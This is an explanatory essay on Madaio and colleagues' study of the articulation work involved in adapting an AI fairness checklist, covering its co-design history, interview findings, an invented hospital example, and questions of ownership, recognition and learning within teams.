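# Michael Madaio and co-authors on the work of adapting an AI fairness checklist

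## The checklist, and the idea of articulation work

Teams that build artificial intelligence systems can use many published resources to find, measure and reduce the harm their systems may do. Most of these responsible AI resources, which include toolkits, playbooks and checklists, are written for a wide range of products and settings. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the new work that arises when a team adapts one such resource, a fairness checklist, to its own system and its own way of developing software. They interviewed thirteen practitioners from seven organizations, who described adapting the checklist as a job in itself, made up largely of planning, coordinating and persuading. The researchers argue that employers and colleagues undervalue this work. It leads to disputes over who should own it, but it may also help team members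 learn to notice possible harms. Michael Madaio, the first author, did the research at Microsoft and is now a senior research scientist at Google Research.

"Contextualizing" is the paper's word for the whole job of adapting the checklist. Customizing is the part in which people change the checklist's own items and structure.

### A checklist made with practitioners

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) describes how Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed the checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who were working on 37 separate products, services or consulting engagements. Madaio, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote both papers, so the 2024 study examines how people adapt a tool that these three researchers helped design.

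The 2020 team had a historical reason for involving practitioners. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote flight-deck checklists and handed them to airlines, which seldom customized them. Pilots then skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks, and so missed critical actions. After a series of crashes in the 1980s, researchers studied the problem and recommended, among other things, allowing customization once a checklist was in use. Surgeons at first refused to use surgical checklists at all. As far as the team could tell, few designers of AI ethics checklists had involved the people who would have to use them.

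The project began with 14 interviews, in which the researchers showed practitioners a surgical checklist as an example but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at their institution drafted a first version of the AI fairness checklist from existing checklists and earlier research. Thirty-eight people then reviewed the draft in two rounds of workshops, with 27 sessions in all. They wrote notes about items they wanted to change, add or remove, and put coloured dots on items their teams would find especially easy or hard. Participants felt strongly that a checklist had to match the way their teams already worked, so the researchers arranged it by the phases of a system's life and listed for each phase some meetings at which teams already pause.

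| Phase | Suggested moments | Examples of what the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Envisioning or greenlighting meetings | Set out the system's purpose, who will use it and whom it may affect |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | Choose datasets and fairness criteria, and decide how much deviation is acceptable |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Test with varied users and break the results down by group |
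| Build | Code and ship reviews | Assess the production system and update its documentation |
| Launch | Ship review before launch | Set up channels for complaints and a way to withdraw the system |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Watch for unexpected users or failures, and revise |

The *AI Fairness Checklist* focuses on fairness-related harms, which fall unequally on groups of people. It lists five kinds: unfair allocation of opportunities, resources or information; worse service for some people than for others; stereotyping; denigration; and over- or underrepresentation.

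The items differ a good deal in how much they leave to the team's judgment. A competent engineer can finish "Update dataset documentation" in an afternoon. Under an item in the Envision phase, the team should consider who stands to gain power through the system and who stands to lose it. Items such as "Establish processes for deciding when to roll back or shut down" fall in between, because the task is clear enough but the team has to work out the threshold. No item sets a numerical standard of fairness. Some participants had feared that a checklist would contain such standards and that teams would game them, and the researchers preferred verbs like "scrutinize", which they hoped would start a conversation.

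In the introduction to the checklist, the authors call it "a starting point for teams to customize" and expect teams to add, revise or remove items. They don't explain how to decide which items to drop or say who should decide. Several workshop participants thought a product manager or someone equivalent would have to tailor the list, as had typically happened with privacy and accessibility checklists. One of the storyboards the researchers used in the workshops also showed a product manager doing this, but the published checklist includes none of it.

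### Why a general-purpose resource leaves a gap

Madaio and colleagues cite several other resources whose designers ask for customization without specifying how to do it or who should. One is a playbook on algorithmic bias by Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors, who write that practices "need to be customized for your organization". The company DrivenData does supply templates that users of its Deon ethics checklist can alter, but altering them takes some skill with GitHub or a command line, which not everyone in responsible AI work has. Researchers at Spotify avoided the problem by writing a checklist for one purpose, finding algorithmic bias in music recommendation, though it would be of little use to a hospital.

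A designer who wants a resource to be used widely has to remove whatever ties it to one product, field or country. Scholars call this decontextualization. It removes much of what a team needs to know about fairness, such as who uses the system, which groups it may disadvantage and what local law requires. Someone has to put that knowledge back before the resource is of much use.

In Madaio and colleagues' account, Shannon Mattern, who has written a history of the toolkit as a design metaphor, argues that a first-aid kit or a travelling salesman's kit is useful because a "skilled practitioner" can adapt its general contents to the case at hand. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. They selected 27 AI ethics toolkits from 57 candidates and studied what work the designers had in mind and who they expected to do it. The work was mostly technical and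 meant for individual engineers and data scientists, even where the designers called fairness a sociotechnical problem, one that involves people and institutions as well as code. Many designers urged teams to consult the people a system might affect, but hardly any explained how. The designers of one toolkit recommended a "neutral" user researcher without saying what neutrality would mean.

A resource that looks universal can also contain local assumptions. Audit-AI, a tool for detecting discriminatory patterns in data and predictions, takes its test of statistical significance and some of its measures of bias from the practice of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Wong, Madaio and Merrill point out that its makers did not ask whether that idea of fairness holds outside American employment. Because the three researchers chose their toolkits for variety and studied documents,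 they could establish what designers leave out but not whether users fill the gaps. To do so, a skilled practitioner would need to know what to change, be able to change it, and have some reason to spend working hours on it. Doubt about whether AI teams contain such people led to the 2024 interviews.

Andrew Selbst and co-authors (2019) use "portability trap" for the belief that something made for one social setting will work in another without significant modification. Madaio and colleagues extend this warning from AI systems to the checklists people apply to them. Their example involves Data Cards, structured documents in which a team records what a dataset contains. One team filled in a Data Card template for a dataset, then modified that template for a second dataset it believed to be similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset,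 and the team left them out again. Customizing the template didn't prevent this, because the team started from a version already fitted to another dataset, and a missing section is much harder to notice than a wrong one.

### Checklists and local discretion

A checklist is a set of steps, unlike a toolkit, which is a collection the user picks from. People in aviation and surgery adopted checklists to standardize what everyone does. In *Of maps and scripts*, Schmidt (1999) uses the flight deck as a clear example. Before engine start, taxi or take-off, the crew must perform every item in order, exactly once. He writes that such a list is "deliberately and carefully designed to reduce local control".

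Kjeld Schmidt disputed a view he associated with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, that plans and procedures are like maps, which travellers consult but which do not determine where they go. Schmidt agreed that no procedure can describe an action exhaustively, but he thought that some procedures serve as scripts, which competent people follow without deliberation unless they have good reason to stop. His main evidence came from a factory that used cards to control production. When a card came back to a workstation, the operator there made another batch of the part named on it. The scheme coped badly with swings in demand, so it depended on operators who knew when to depart from it. They would sometimes keep the card for a rarely needed part in a back pocket until a rush order had gone through. Managers who learned of this approved, and the chief executive said that the firm would have gone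 bust without these workers.

Whether a procedure can serve as a script depends, in Schmidt's analysis, on how far its designers can work out in advance the ways in which tasks depend on one another. By that test a general-purpose fairness checklist fits its own genre poorly. The steps before take-off are known. The ways in which an unspecified AI system might harm unspecified people are not, and Madaio, Stark and colleagues accordingly looked to structural engineering for a model, where a checklist serves to ensure that the parties have met and discussed risks that nobody could have listed beforehand. The format nonetheless raises the expectation of a complete set of tasks. That mismatch is why the 2024 team chose to study a checklist: if people must interpret and rebuild even a resource whose form promises clear instructions, the tension between general and specific guidance should be easy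 to see. (Some scholars think that a degree of vagueness, left on purpose, does users good, and call it positive ambiguity.)

### The work that lets other work happen

In *The Articulation of Project Work*, the sociologist Anselm Strauss (1988) defined articulation work as "the specifics of putting together tasks, task sequences, task clusters", and even larger units such as subprojects, so that work keeps flowing. It is part of a wider articulation process, which includes everything people do to put the elements of a project together and keep them together, such as securing resources, dividing the labour, matching people's motives to their tasks and supervising the result. People do this by negotiating, persuading and teaching, and sometimes by manipulating or coercing one another. Strauss thought that even well-planned projects need articulation, because experienced teams on familiar projects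 still run into unexpected problems.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star emphasize repair. In *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a section of their book *Sorting Things Out* (1999), they describe articulation work as "work that gets things back on track in the face of the unexpected". They refer to earlier uses of the term by Elihu Gerson and Star (1986) and by Schmidt and Liam Bannon (1992), the latter in computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people work together using computers. Bowker and Star give the example of a talk whose host has forgotten to order a projector. The primary task is giving the talk, while printing the slides and assembling a handout before the audience sits down is articulation work, which no one will remember if it goes well.

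The same distinction applies to a fairness checklist. Measuring whether a model makes more errors for one group than for another is a primary task. Articulation work includes deciding that the item applies to this product, persuading a manager to allow a week for it, and finding the colleague who can get the data.

Madaio and colleagues use the term "articulation work" broadly. Their quotation from Strauss combines his definition of it with his description of the wider process, and they count planning, negotiation, persuasion and acquiring resources as articulation work, though Strauss classed some of these under other headings. The broad usage does little harm in a study of what work exists. It would matter more to someone measuring how much articulation work a checklist causes, since the total would depend heavily on which activities were counted.

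Articulation work can also go unrecognized. Strauss thought that everyone on a project does some of it, but he distinguished explicit articulation work, which an organization assigns to a coordinator, from the implicit kind. His example of implicit work was that of the research secretary, whom colleagues consider invaluable but seldom praise. According to Madaio and colleagues, technical organizations are especially likely to overlook such work. Written procedures omit it, software tools do little to support it, and engineers and their managers tend to value it less than technical skill. A team may therefore schedule time for a fairness assessment but not for the meetings that make it possible.

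In later writing, which the 2024 paper also draws on, Suchman argues that design continues after a product ships, because designers cannot foresee every setting in which people will use it. Users "take up the work of design" when they integrate a tool into their surroundings, configure it, maintain it and alter it. On this view, a manager who deletes four items from the fairness checklist and adds one on medical privacy is designing the checklist as much as the researchers who ran the original workshops were, though the manager probably has less time and does not have the help of the 48 practitioners.

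## What 13 practitioners said adapting the checklist involves

Madaio and colleagues used a retrospective contextual inquiry, in which people reconstruct a long process during an interview, with relevant documents in front of them. In an ordinary contextual inquiry, the researcher sits with people while they work. That would be hard to do here because a manager may rewrite a checklist over a long period and partly in meetings.

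In interviews of about 60 minutes, participants described a recent project and how their team had dealt with fairness in it. The researchers then showed them the AI fairness checklist and asked them to think aloud while customizing it for their own systems. Participants also drew storyboards of how they had customized or would customize a checklist, and commented on storyboards that others had drawn. Only one of the four authors coded the transcripts, attaching labels such as "assigning tasks to team members" to passages and grouping the labels into themes. The authors then discussed the themes until they agreed.

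The 13 participants came from seven organizations, mostly large technology companies but also small ones and one public-sector agency. They included data scientists, engineers, managers, a designer, a policy adviser and a sales specialist. The researchers recruited them through direct emails, message boards about AI fairness and other participants' contacts, so the participants were probably more interested in AI fairness than most of their colleagues.

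Three of the 13 practitioners had used this checklist (a research manager, a product manager and a data scientist), and a data science manager had used Deon, DrivenData's ethics checklist. The other nine had never worked with an AI ethics checklist. Two of them had used checklists only for sales and solutions architecture, and seven had used none. Most of the answers are therefore about what people would do rather than what they had done.

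Interviews like these are good evidence of the kinds of work people remember or expect, but not of how much work there is. The paper doesn't measure how long adapting takes, how many items teams change, or whether a customized checklist ever prevented a harm. The researchers interviewed people individually, but much of what participants described was negotiation with colleagues, who might remember it differently. Madaio and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have forgotten or withheld things, that the sample may not be representative, and that other resources might create different work. In 2020, they planned to evaluate the checklist in pilot studies with teams, which would have answered some of these questions, but the 2024 interviews are not such a pilot.

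### Customizing the items

The data science manager, who consulted on health projects, gave the most concrete account of past practice. The team took a checklist "off the shelf" and added concerns specific to the field, such as not sharing information protected by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The manager had used Deon, so the account is probably about that checklist and not the one in the study. The added rule is also about privacy, not about harm that falls unequally on different groups. Other participants expected to add policy requirements from their own fields.

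Participants were more hesitant to remove items. The product manager, who had used the fairness checklist, asked whether a team could skip stages that weren't relevant to it. The *AI Fairness Checklist* allows this, but some participants doubted that they had the knowledge or autonomy to make major changes.

Some wanted to regroup the items in the six phases. The policy adviser would have treated the checklist as "a sort of modular system", with groups of items for generating ideas, testing fairness and identifying affected people. The researchers had chosen the phases to match teams' workflows, but evidently one workflow doesn't suit everyone. Some items depend on others, though. A team sets fairness criteria in the Define phase and measures them in the Prototype phase, and if its data later departs from the original definitions, it should go back and revise them. A team that moves fairness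 testing into a separate module has to preserve those links itself.

Participants generally expected a PM (a project, program or product manager) to work out with data scientists which checklist items applied. A few would also have consulted people outside the team. The data scientist who worked in health wanted to consult clinicians, nurses and even the person who does the billing.

Adapting a checklist can also mean making new material. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), practitioners who build recommender systems said they reused fairness metrics from earlier projects in their first prototypes. By the end of the collaboration stage, they had typically developed about five new ones. A team adapting a checklist item on measuring fairness may also need to develop new metrics.

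### Fitting the checklist into reviews and tools

Teams still have to decide when to use a customized checklist. The data science manager's team discussed its ethics checklist in a session of the half-day kickoff meeting or in a separate meeting. The policy adviser preferred to "shoehorn" fairness into reviews that teams already had to complete, such as privacy reviews, and to make the change look as small as possible. The adviser explained that people were suffering from "review fatigue" and that the subjects overlapped.

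Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, describe a case where this worked. They interviewed or held workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly declined to adopt them. The company already required every team to fill in a form with ten privacy questions before launching a product or feature, and the data scientist and a teammate got fairness questions added to it. Nobody had to persuade teams to fill it in, and people elsewhere in the company began asking to work on fairness.

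The data scientist still doubted that the arrangement could last, and wanted leaders to provide resources for fairness in its own right. Madaio and colleagues warn that teams can overlook fairness when it is combined with privacy, and that departments may dispute who is responsible for which part of a joint review. Privacy and fairness can also conflict. A privacy reviewer may want a team to collect less information about people's race or disability, while the team may need that information to compare error rates between groups. If fairness is a few questions at the end of a privacy form, the privacy reviewer is likely to settle the conflict.

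Many companies also can't attach fairness work to a privacy process. Everyone in the 2023 study who did so worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees. In 2020, participants from startups told Madaio and colleagues that they had no formal process for any part of software development, so they had nothing to attach a checklist to.

Other participants in the 2024 study wanted to connect the checklist to their development methods and software. A cloud solutions architect said that clients liked templates they could attach to a method they already followed, such as CRISP-DM, a standard sequence of steps for data-mining projects. The architect also wanted the checklist inside the platforms that clients use to plan, test and release software. But many organizations use proprietary tools that are hard to extend, and many participants said they had to create their own makeshift processes and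 tools.

Even where a team can add the checklist to its software, the two may fit badly. Development tools often treat a task as something to finish once before the project moves on, but much of the checklist involves repeated work. In the Evolve phase, for example, a team should revisit items from the earlier phases at regular intervals, as society's norms and expectations change. An engineer who marks an item "done" may therefore hide work that the team has to repeat.

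### Turning prompts into tasks

Some items don't yet describe a specific task. The policy adviser "loved" the prompt about who gains and who loses power through a system, but expected any colleague who received it to ask what to do about it. Somebody has to choose an action, assign it to a person, set a date and decide how urgent it is. For a tool that schedules shifts, the action might be to spend a week interviewing shift workers about which choices they would lose.

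The adviser thought the mental effort of this translation would surprise teams, and wanted guidance on which items a team must do immediately and which could wait. Many participants did not know who in their organization had the power to set these priorities. Madaio and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a team may worsen existing inequities if it starts with the harms that affect its largest groups of users or its highest-paying markets.

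All three quotations about translation in this part of the paper come from the policy adviser, who had never used a checklist. The researchers write that "some participants" found translation difficult, without saying how many or whether they included the three people who had tried it. Translation may well be the hardest part of adapting a checklist, but readers have no first-hand account to check that against.

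### An illustration: one item in a hospital project

The following example is invented, not taken from the study. A company is building a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate within a day, so that nurses can check on them sooner. In the Prototype phase, the team has reached item 3.4.a, which covers user testing with diverse stakeholders and breaking down the results by group. The model has already met the team's fairness criteria, which compare error rates by race, sex and age. The item explicitly calls for testing anyway, because a system may cause harms that its criteria don't cover.

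To **customize** the item, the team decides that it applies and then edits it. The team names both the nurses, who will use the model, and the patients, who will bear the consequences. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues described a similar risk in predictive policing, where a researcher might consult the police and miss the communities most affected. The item lists several forms of testing to consider. The team deletes online experiments because withholding alerts at random could hurt someone. It also deletes "dogfooding", in which a company's employees try its product, because these employees aren't ward nurses. It keeps a field pilot and adds a condition on handling patient records under HIPAA.

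**Integrating.** The team takes its request for demographic data to the hospital's privacy review and puts the pilot results on the agenda of the meeting that decides whether the project goes ahead. It also creates a ticket in its project software. The *AI Fairness Checklist* repeats the test in the Build phase, for the production system, so someone must make sure the ticket reopens.

**Translating.** The edited item becomes five tasks:

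| Task | Owner | Due | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which groups of patients to compare | Data scientist and senior nurse | Week 1 | Before the pilot |
| Get permission to use demographic data | Product manager | Week 3 | Before the pilot |
| Recruit nurses from day and night shifts | User researcher | Week 4 | Before the pilot |
| Run the pilot and compare missed cases by group | Data scientist | Week 12 | Before the decision meeting |
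| Interview patients and their families | User researcher | Week 12 | After the meeting, if time is short |

The interviews with patients are the easiest task to postpone. Most participants in the 2020 workshops also thought getting feedback from diverse stakeholders would be difficult, partly for lack of resources, though many agreed it was important.

The senior nurse suggests comparing patients who need an interpreter with those who don't. The pilot covers 600 patients, 30 of whom need an interpreter. Three of the 30 deteriorate, and the model misses one. Among the other 570 patients, 57 deteriorate and the model misses ten. The miss rates are 33% and 18%, but the first is based on only three patients. If the model had caught one more of them, that rate would have been zero, and if it had missed one more, the rate would have been 67%.

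Suppose the team has finished all five tasks. It had earlier agreed how far results could deviate from its fairness criteria, but that limit doesn't help because the criteria don't cover language. The team could extend the pilot, record its doubts and continue, or stop. Before it can move on, someone has to declare the item complete.

### How much of this is articulation work?

Madaio and colleagues use "articulation work" in their title to describe adapting as a whole. Microsoft's web page for the paper gives a slightly different title, "The Articulation Work of Customizing AI Fairness Checklists", in which the term covers even editing items.

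In one passage of their discussion, Madaio and colleagues seem to use the term "articulation work" more narrowly. They distinguish the initial work of customizing and integrating a checklist from "ongoing communicative work", and call the ongoing part "articulation work". This part consists of translating items into tasks, assigning them, setting dates and priorities, and reviewing the results. The narrower use may just be loose phrasing, because they then cite Strauss's view that articulation work does not happen only at the beginning of a project, which implies that some of it does happen then.

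*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) gives another narrow definition, also based on Strauss: the scheduling, adjusting and reconciling that a project requires but that are not its substance. The two narrow definitions classify several tasks differently.

| Task | Is it ongoing communication? | Is it coordination, not substance? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks and setting dates and priorities | Yes | Yes |
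| Agreeing with privacy reviewers on the use of patient data | No, part of integrating | Yes |
| Choosing which groups of patients to compare | Yes, part of translating | No |
| Writing a new item on health privacy | No, part of customizing | No |
| Building software to connect the checklist to a team's tools | No, part of integrating | No |

Only assigning, setting dates for and ranking tasks clearly fits both Strauss's definition of articulation work and the wider sense used in the paper's title. Writing checklist items and building software fit only the wider sense. Regrouping the phases may also fit Strauss's definition, which includes putting together sequences of tasks.

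The choice of patient groups matters most here because it partly determines what fairness will mean for this model, even though it looks like preparation for the test. A manager who sees it as coordination might assign it to whoever keeps the schedule, and that person may not know which patients the ward tends to overlook.

### How a later review read the study

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) collected 161 empirical studies of practitioners between October 2024 and August 2025 and reviewed them in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote both the review and the checklist study. According to the review, Madaio and colleagues "observed" that data scientists, product managers and others "actively customized checklist items" and integrated them into existing workflows and tools. The reviewers call this a notable shift from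 earlier findings that teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work.

The study provides limited evidence of how practitioners customize checklists at work. The researchers watched them customize one, but during an interview and at the researchers' request. Only four of the 13 had used any AI ethics checklist, and they described it from memory. The study also doesn't establish a shift over time, because neither the 2020 sample nor the 2024 one was representative, and the researchers recruited them for different purposes. The journal received the later paper in January 2023, so the interviews probably took place in 2022 or earlier, closer to the 2020 study than the publication dates suggest.

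Few studies in the field provide better evidence. Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies that used interviews, 28 that used surveys and 26 that used workshops, but only three that used contextual inquiry and two that ran controlled experiments. They recommend that researchers spend longer with teams, but note that access to practitioners is hard to get.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a more modest way to study team members together, a 90-minute workshop at a startup. Until then, one governance officer had worked alone to translate legal requirements for technical colleagues. In a follow-up survey, seven of eight participants agreed that governance requirements competed with product improvements for limited time and resources. A similar session on the fairness checklist would let researchers hear colleagues disagree about which items to keep, but the researchers would have to return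 months later to find out whether anyone had done the tasks.

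## Who does the work, who decides, and what teams learn

Participants in the 2024 study mostly left customizing the checklist to PMs because PMs already handled compliance. The product manager said that on their team, a PM scopes each project at the start and completes the legal and compliance requirements. A fairness checklist seemed like another such requirement.

A PM can seldom adapt the checklist alone, yet many AI teams have no regular way for a PM to consult data scientists or outside experts. The PM is therefore responsible for a checklist that depends on colleagues who may have other managers and deadlines.

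### Jobs without an owner

Even when a PM customizes the checklist, several jobs still have no owner, including maintaining the adapted template from one project to the next. The cloud solutions architect called this a "gray zone" and said that a template without an owner sometimes stops developing. If a team discovers mid-project that an item is missing, it may have no one to tell, and the next team will start from the old version.

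Participants were also unsure who should judge whether a team had completed an item, or what completing it would mean. This hardly matters for "Update dataset documentation", but it can matter for a test. In the invented hospital project, the model missed one of the three deteriorating patients who needed an interpreter. A data scientist could reasonably call that test finished while the senior nurse called it inconclusive.

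The product manager asked who has the authority to say "go" or "no-go" once a fairness assessment has found that a system works worse for some groups, and whether that person should be senior or an expert in fairness. Some checklist items tell the team to consider abandoning development or rolling back a system already in use. A team can't take those items seriously unless someone has the power to stop the project.

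Articulation work also increases when checklist items have no owner. In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) borrow an idea from Joan Fujimura's research on cancer laboratories that a clear division of labour reduces articulation work, while uncertainty increases it because people who can't plan have to coordinate as they go. They applied this to ten senior computer scientists in Europe, not to product teams, but it plausibly applies in companies too. If no one is assigned to approve the user-testing item, the PM has to find somebody willing to take responsibility for it, and may have to search again for the next item.

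Madaio and colleagues found tensions over ownership among nearly all their participants. But all six quotations in that part of the paper come from three people: the solutions architect, the product manager and the data science manager. All three had used some kind of checklist at work, so they probably knew the problem better than most of the sample, but only the product manager had used this fairness checklist.

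### An adviser with authority, or a tool for starting arguments

The product manager wanted teams to fill in the checklist for every project and have a trained adviser on the team read it. The adviser would point out what the team had overlooked, ask how it planned to respond and, if necessary, question whether the project should continue. Most participants felt that no one on their team, or even elsewhere in their organization, had enough expertise to do this.

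Madaio and colleagues see this proposal as reflecting a desire to "offload responsibility". If an adviser will catch the omissions, a data scientist has less reason to look for them. The adviser also learns mainly what the team chose to write down. The policy adviser said it is also hard for reviewers without technical training to tell whether a technical team has really followed the guidance.

A data science manager feared that a compliance officer would make every project complete the checklist and that people would treat it as "busywork". The manager preferred to think of the checklist as "a grassroots thing". Data scientists rarely make the final decision, but a checklist can give them the words to raise a concern with the people who do. This keeps the people who know the model best involved, although the decision-makers can still hear the concern and change nothing.

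Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes a similar case from outside AI fairness. In 2018 Francine, who worked on user experience at a software company, learned that one of its clients was involved in harming migrant families. She and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to helping the client. Designers of ethics tools hope people will notice problems and speak up in this way. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a chief officer replied, in effect, that she should do her job, and the company hired an outside contractor to do the work instead.

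Companies can combine formal authority with persuasion. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI where they work, nearly all at large technology companies. One said that internal policies reduced the need to argue for each piece of work, and another described a review committee that could keep a product from shipping until it met a minimum standard. But many avoided invoking policy while other approaches might still work. One compared policy to a hammer, best used to tap a nail lightly until it holds, so that someone else can take over. This suggests that an approver may be most useful when everyone knows they exist but the team seldom has to call on them.

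Both arrangements depend on people wanting roughly the same thing. The solutions architect, who advised several client organizations, said that executives there cared about responsible AI, while middle managers cared about performance and metrics. The architect also said that experienced data scientists cared about responsible AI, but younger ones had absorbed a "Kaggle culture", after the website where people compete to build the highest-scoring models. This is one consultant's impression of clients, but if it is accurate, a PM who needs a week for fairness testing may not get it even when executives support the work, because the manager in between is focused on performance and metrics.

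The data science manager added that the checklist is for people who are "engaging in good faith", and did not know how to get companies to do that. Customizing the checklist makes this problem worse, because a team that wants to avoid trouble can delete the items it expects to fail and then truthfully report that it has completed its checklist. An approver who sees only the customized version will not notice, so approvers also need to see the deleted items and the reasons for deleting them.

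### Is the work undervalued?

In their introduction, Madaio and colleagues write that practitioners' colleagues and employers undervalue and fail to recognize the work of adapting the checklist. Participants' complaints in the interviews were somewhat different, and concerned missing owners, too little time and gaps in expertise. Nobody quoted in the paper complains of getting no credit for adapting a checklist, or of losing a promotion to a colleague who did technical work. The researchers base their claim that the work is undervalued largely on earlier literature, such as Papoutsi and Brown's work on privacy.

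Lack of time may mean that an employer doesn't value the work, that the company is short of money, or that no manager has realized the work exists. Giving work low priority, failing to notice it and failing to reward it are different things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Low priority is the explanation with the most support. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners have to fit their evaluations into schedules and budgets that product teams set. Leaders hire for product development first, and some employees choose other work because it comes with more resources. The count shows how widespread the complaint is but doesn't measure how severe the problem is. Researchers also report in more than 120 studies that practitioners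 lack the expertise for responsible AI work, an explanation that fits the 2024 interviews at least as well. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that teams often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness.

These findings compare responsible AI with the rest of a company's work. The checklist study makes a narrower claim, that organizations value the social and organizational side of responsible AI less than the technical side. The findings don't establish this, because a company could neglect both sides equally. The review does include some more relevant evidence, that researchers repeatedly found a shortage of staff in design, policy and user-facing roles, who might do much of the adapting. However, Deng and colleagues also report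 that some companies have created dedicated responsible AI jobs, and that some now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, although it is often still unclear who is responsible for the documentation.

In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) explain why teams compromise on fairness without assuming that they consider it unimportant. They interviewed 21 experts from universities and industry about evaluating fairness in companies, and identified three constraints: practitioners have to balance competing interests, lack power or access, and need other people's support. Practitioners respond by "satisficing", which means looking for a satisfactory result instead of a perfect one when time, information and mental resources are limited. Smith (2025) takes the term from Herbert Simon in the dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable*. For example, a team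 that can't get data on patients' languages might compare error rates by age and sex, record the gap and continue with the evaluation. The researchers call the process by which such constraints lead to compromises "pragmatic fairness".

If Smith and colleagues are right, more appreciation would do little to help a PM who can't get the data or stop a launch. But their findings don't rule out that the work is undervalued, since colleagues who valued it would presumably need less persuading. Satisficing also requires someone who can say which result is satisfactory, and participants in the checklist study could not name that person. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Madaio co-wrote both, and he and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan sat on Smith's dissertation committee.

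Interviews by Duran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about recognition. Only eight of the 22 advocates they interviewed had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Another six trained or advised teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight raised the subject when it was relevant to their ordinary work. One said that leaders claimed to love responsible AI but left it out of the company's formal objectives, and that people weren't getting recognition for it. Several wondered how long they could keep going.

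One advocate also described work very similar to adapting a checklist. Teams given a general company resource came back with so many questions that it sometimes made more sense to spend an afternoon writing a page for a single team. An employer that counts only finished products would give little credit for that work.

The 22 people interviewed had identified themselves as advocates, 16 of them worked for one company, and the researchers didn't interview their managers. Their accounts show that people who push for responsible AI often feel unrewarded. A study of whether employers reward them less would have to compare their promotions or performance ratings with those of similar colleagues.

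### The risk of being seen

Duran and colleagues conclude that companies should make advocacy visible, recognize it formally and reward it. Wong, who also led the study of 27 AI ethics toolkits, is more cautious. He draws on an argument by Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss that making work visible can also bring more surveillance. People whose work conflicts with what their leaders want may prefer to keep it hidden from them. Exposure could damage their reputations or put them out of work, particularly in the United States, where workers have few legal protections.

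What the 22 advocates said and did supports this warning to some extent. Many asked the researchers not to reveal their employer or formal role. One avoided the term "responsible AI" with a product team and talked about good user experience instead. Another prepared a business case for an executive, who kept treating it as an accusation of racism. Some advocates made progress partly because their colleagues didn't think of their work as responsible AI work, so they would lose a useful tactic if their company required them to log it under that heading.

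We don't know how often visibility leads to retaliation. Wong makes a conceptual argument from earlier research and does not report that Francine's company punished her. He also doesn't recommend hiding all of this work. Performance evaluations could include it where that helps the person doing it, and standard product reviews could explicitly make room for it. A toolkit's designers could include instructions for putting its results into language that other departments understand.

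When exposure would be dangerous, Wong looks for support that doesn't require it. Teachers can prepare students for the non-technical parts of the job, and advocates can find allies by building communities. Researchers can try to change standards and laws so that responsibility doesn't fall on whichever employee is willing to speak up.

When a team customizes a checklist, an approver needs to know which items the team changed and why, but not necessarily which employee argued to keep an item that a manager wanted to delete. A company could record the changes in the team's name and still credit individuals for the hours they spent, although in a team of four everyone would know who had argued for the item anyway.

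### Adapting as a way of learning

Madaio and colleagues also describe adapting the checklist as a sensitizing process, through which team members learn to notice possible fairness-related harms. To decide whether an item applies, a team has to discuss who will use its system and what could go wrong for them. These discussions may give people from different professions a common way of talking about fairness. Nearly all participants said their colleagues differed in how much they knew. A machine learning engineer spoke of "a steep learning curve for a lot of engineers", and the product manager wondered whether the team's data scientists had the right training.

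The data science manager, for example, said the team had discussed early on whether its model should include race or gender, and had agreed that this depended on the model's purpose. When someone raised the question again later, colleagues could refer back to that conversation. This model was meant to measure differences between groups, so it had to include those attributes.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether women wait longer for pain relief than men with the same injuries. A model without sex as a variable may predict waiting times well, but it can't estimate that difference. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring such variables. A team that has already agreed on why it needs them is less likely to do this, and doesn't have to repeat the argument every month.

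The example shows that an early conversation can save time and give colleagues something to refer to. It is weaker evidence that adapting a checklist produced these benefits. The manager had used Deon, not the AI fairness checklist, and the team might have had the same discussion at its kickoff meeting without a checklist.

Other participants described the effect more generally. A data scientist who had used the fairness checklist called it a way to "sensitize people" to the importance of fairness. The solutions architect thought the main result of a checklist was awareness, which people acquire after going through it a few times, but this architect's experience was with checklists for sales and solutions architecture. Participants reported or expected learning, but Madaio and colleagues did not test what anyone knew before and after adapting the checklist.

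The idea is also somewhat circular, because a team needs to know about possible harms to adapt a checklist well, and adapting the checklist is supposed to teach the team about them. A team that has never thought about disability may delete the item that would have prompted it to. Repetition may help, as the architect suggested, and so may a colleague or outside expert who objects to the deletion.

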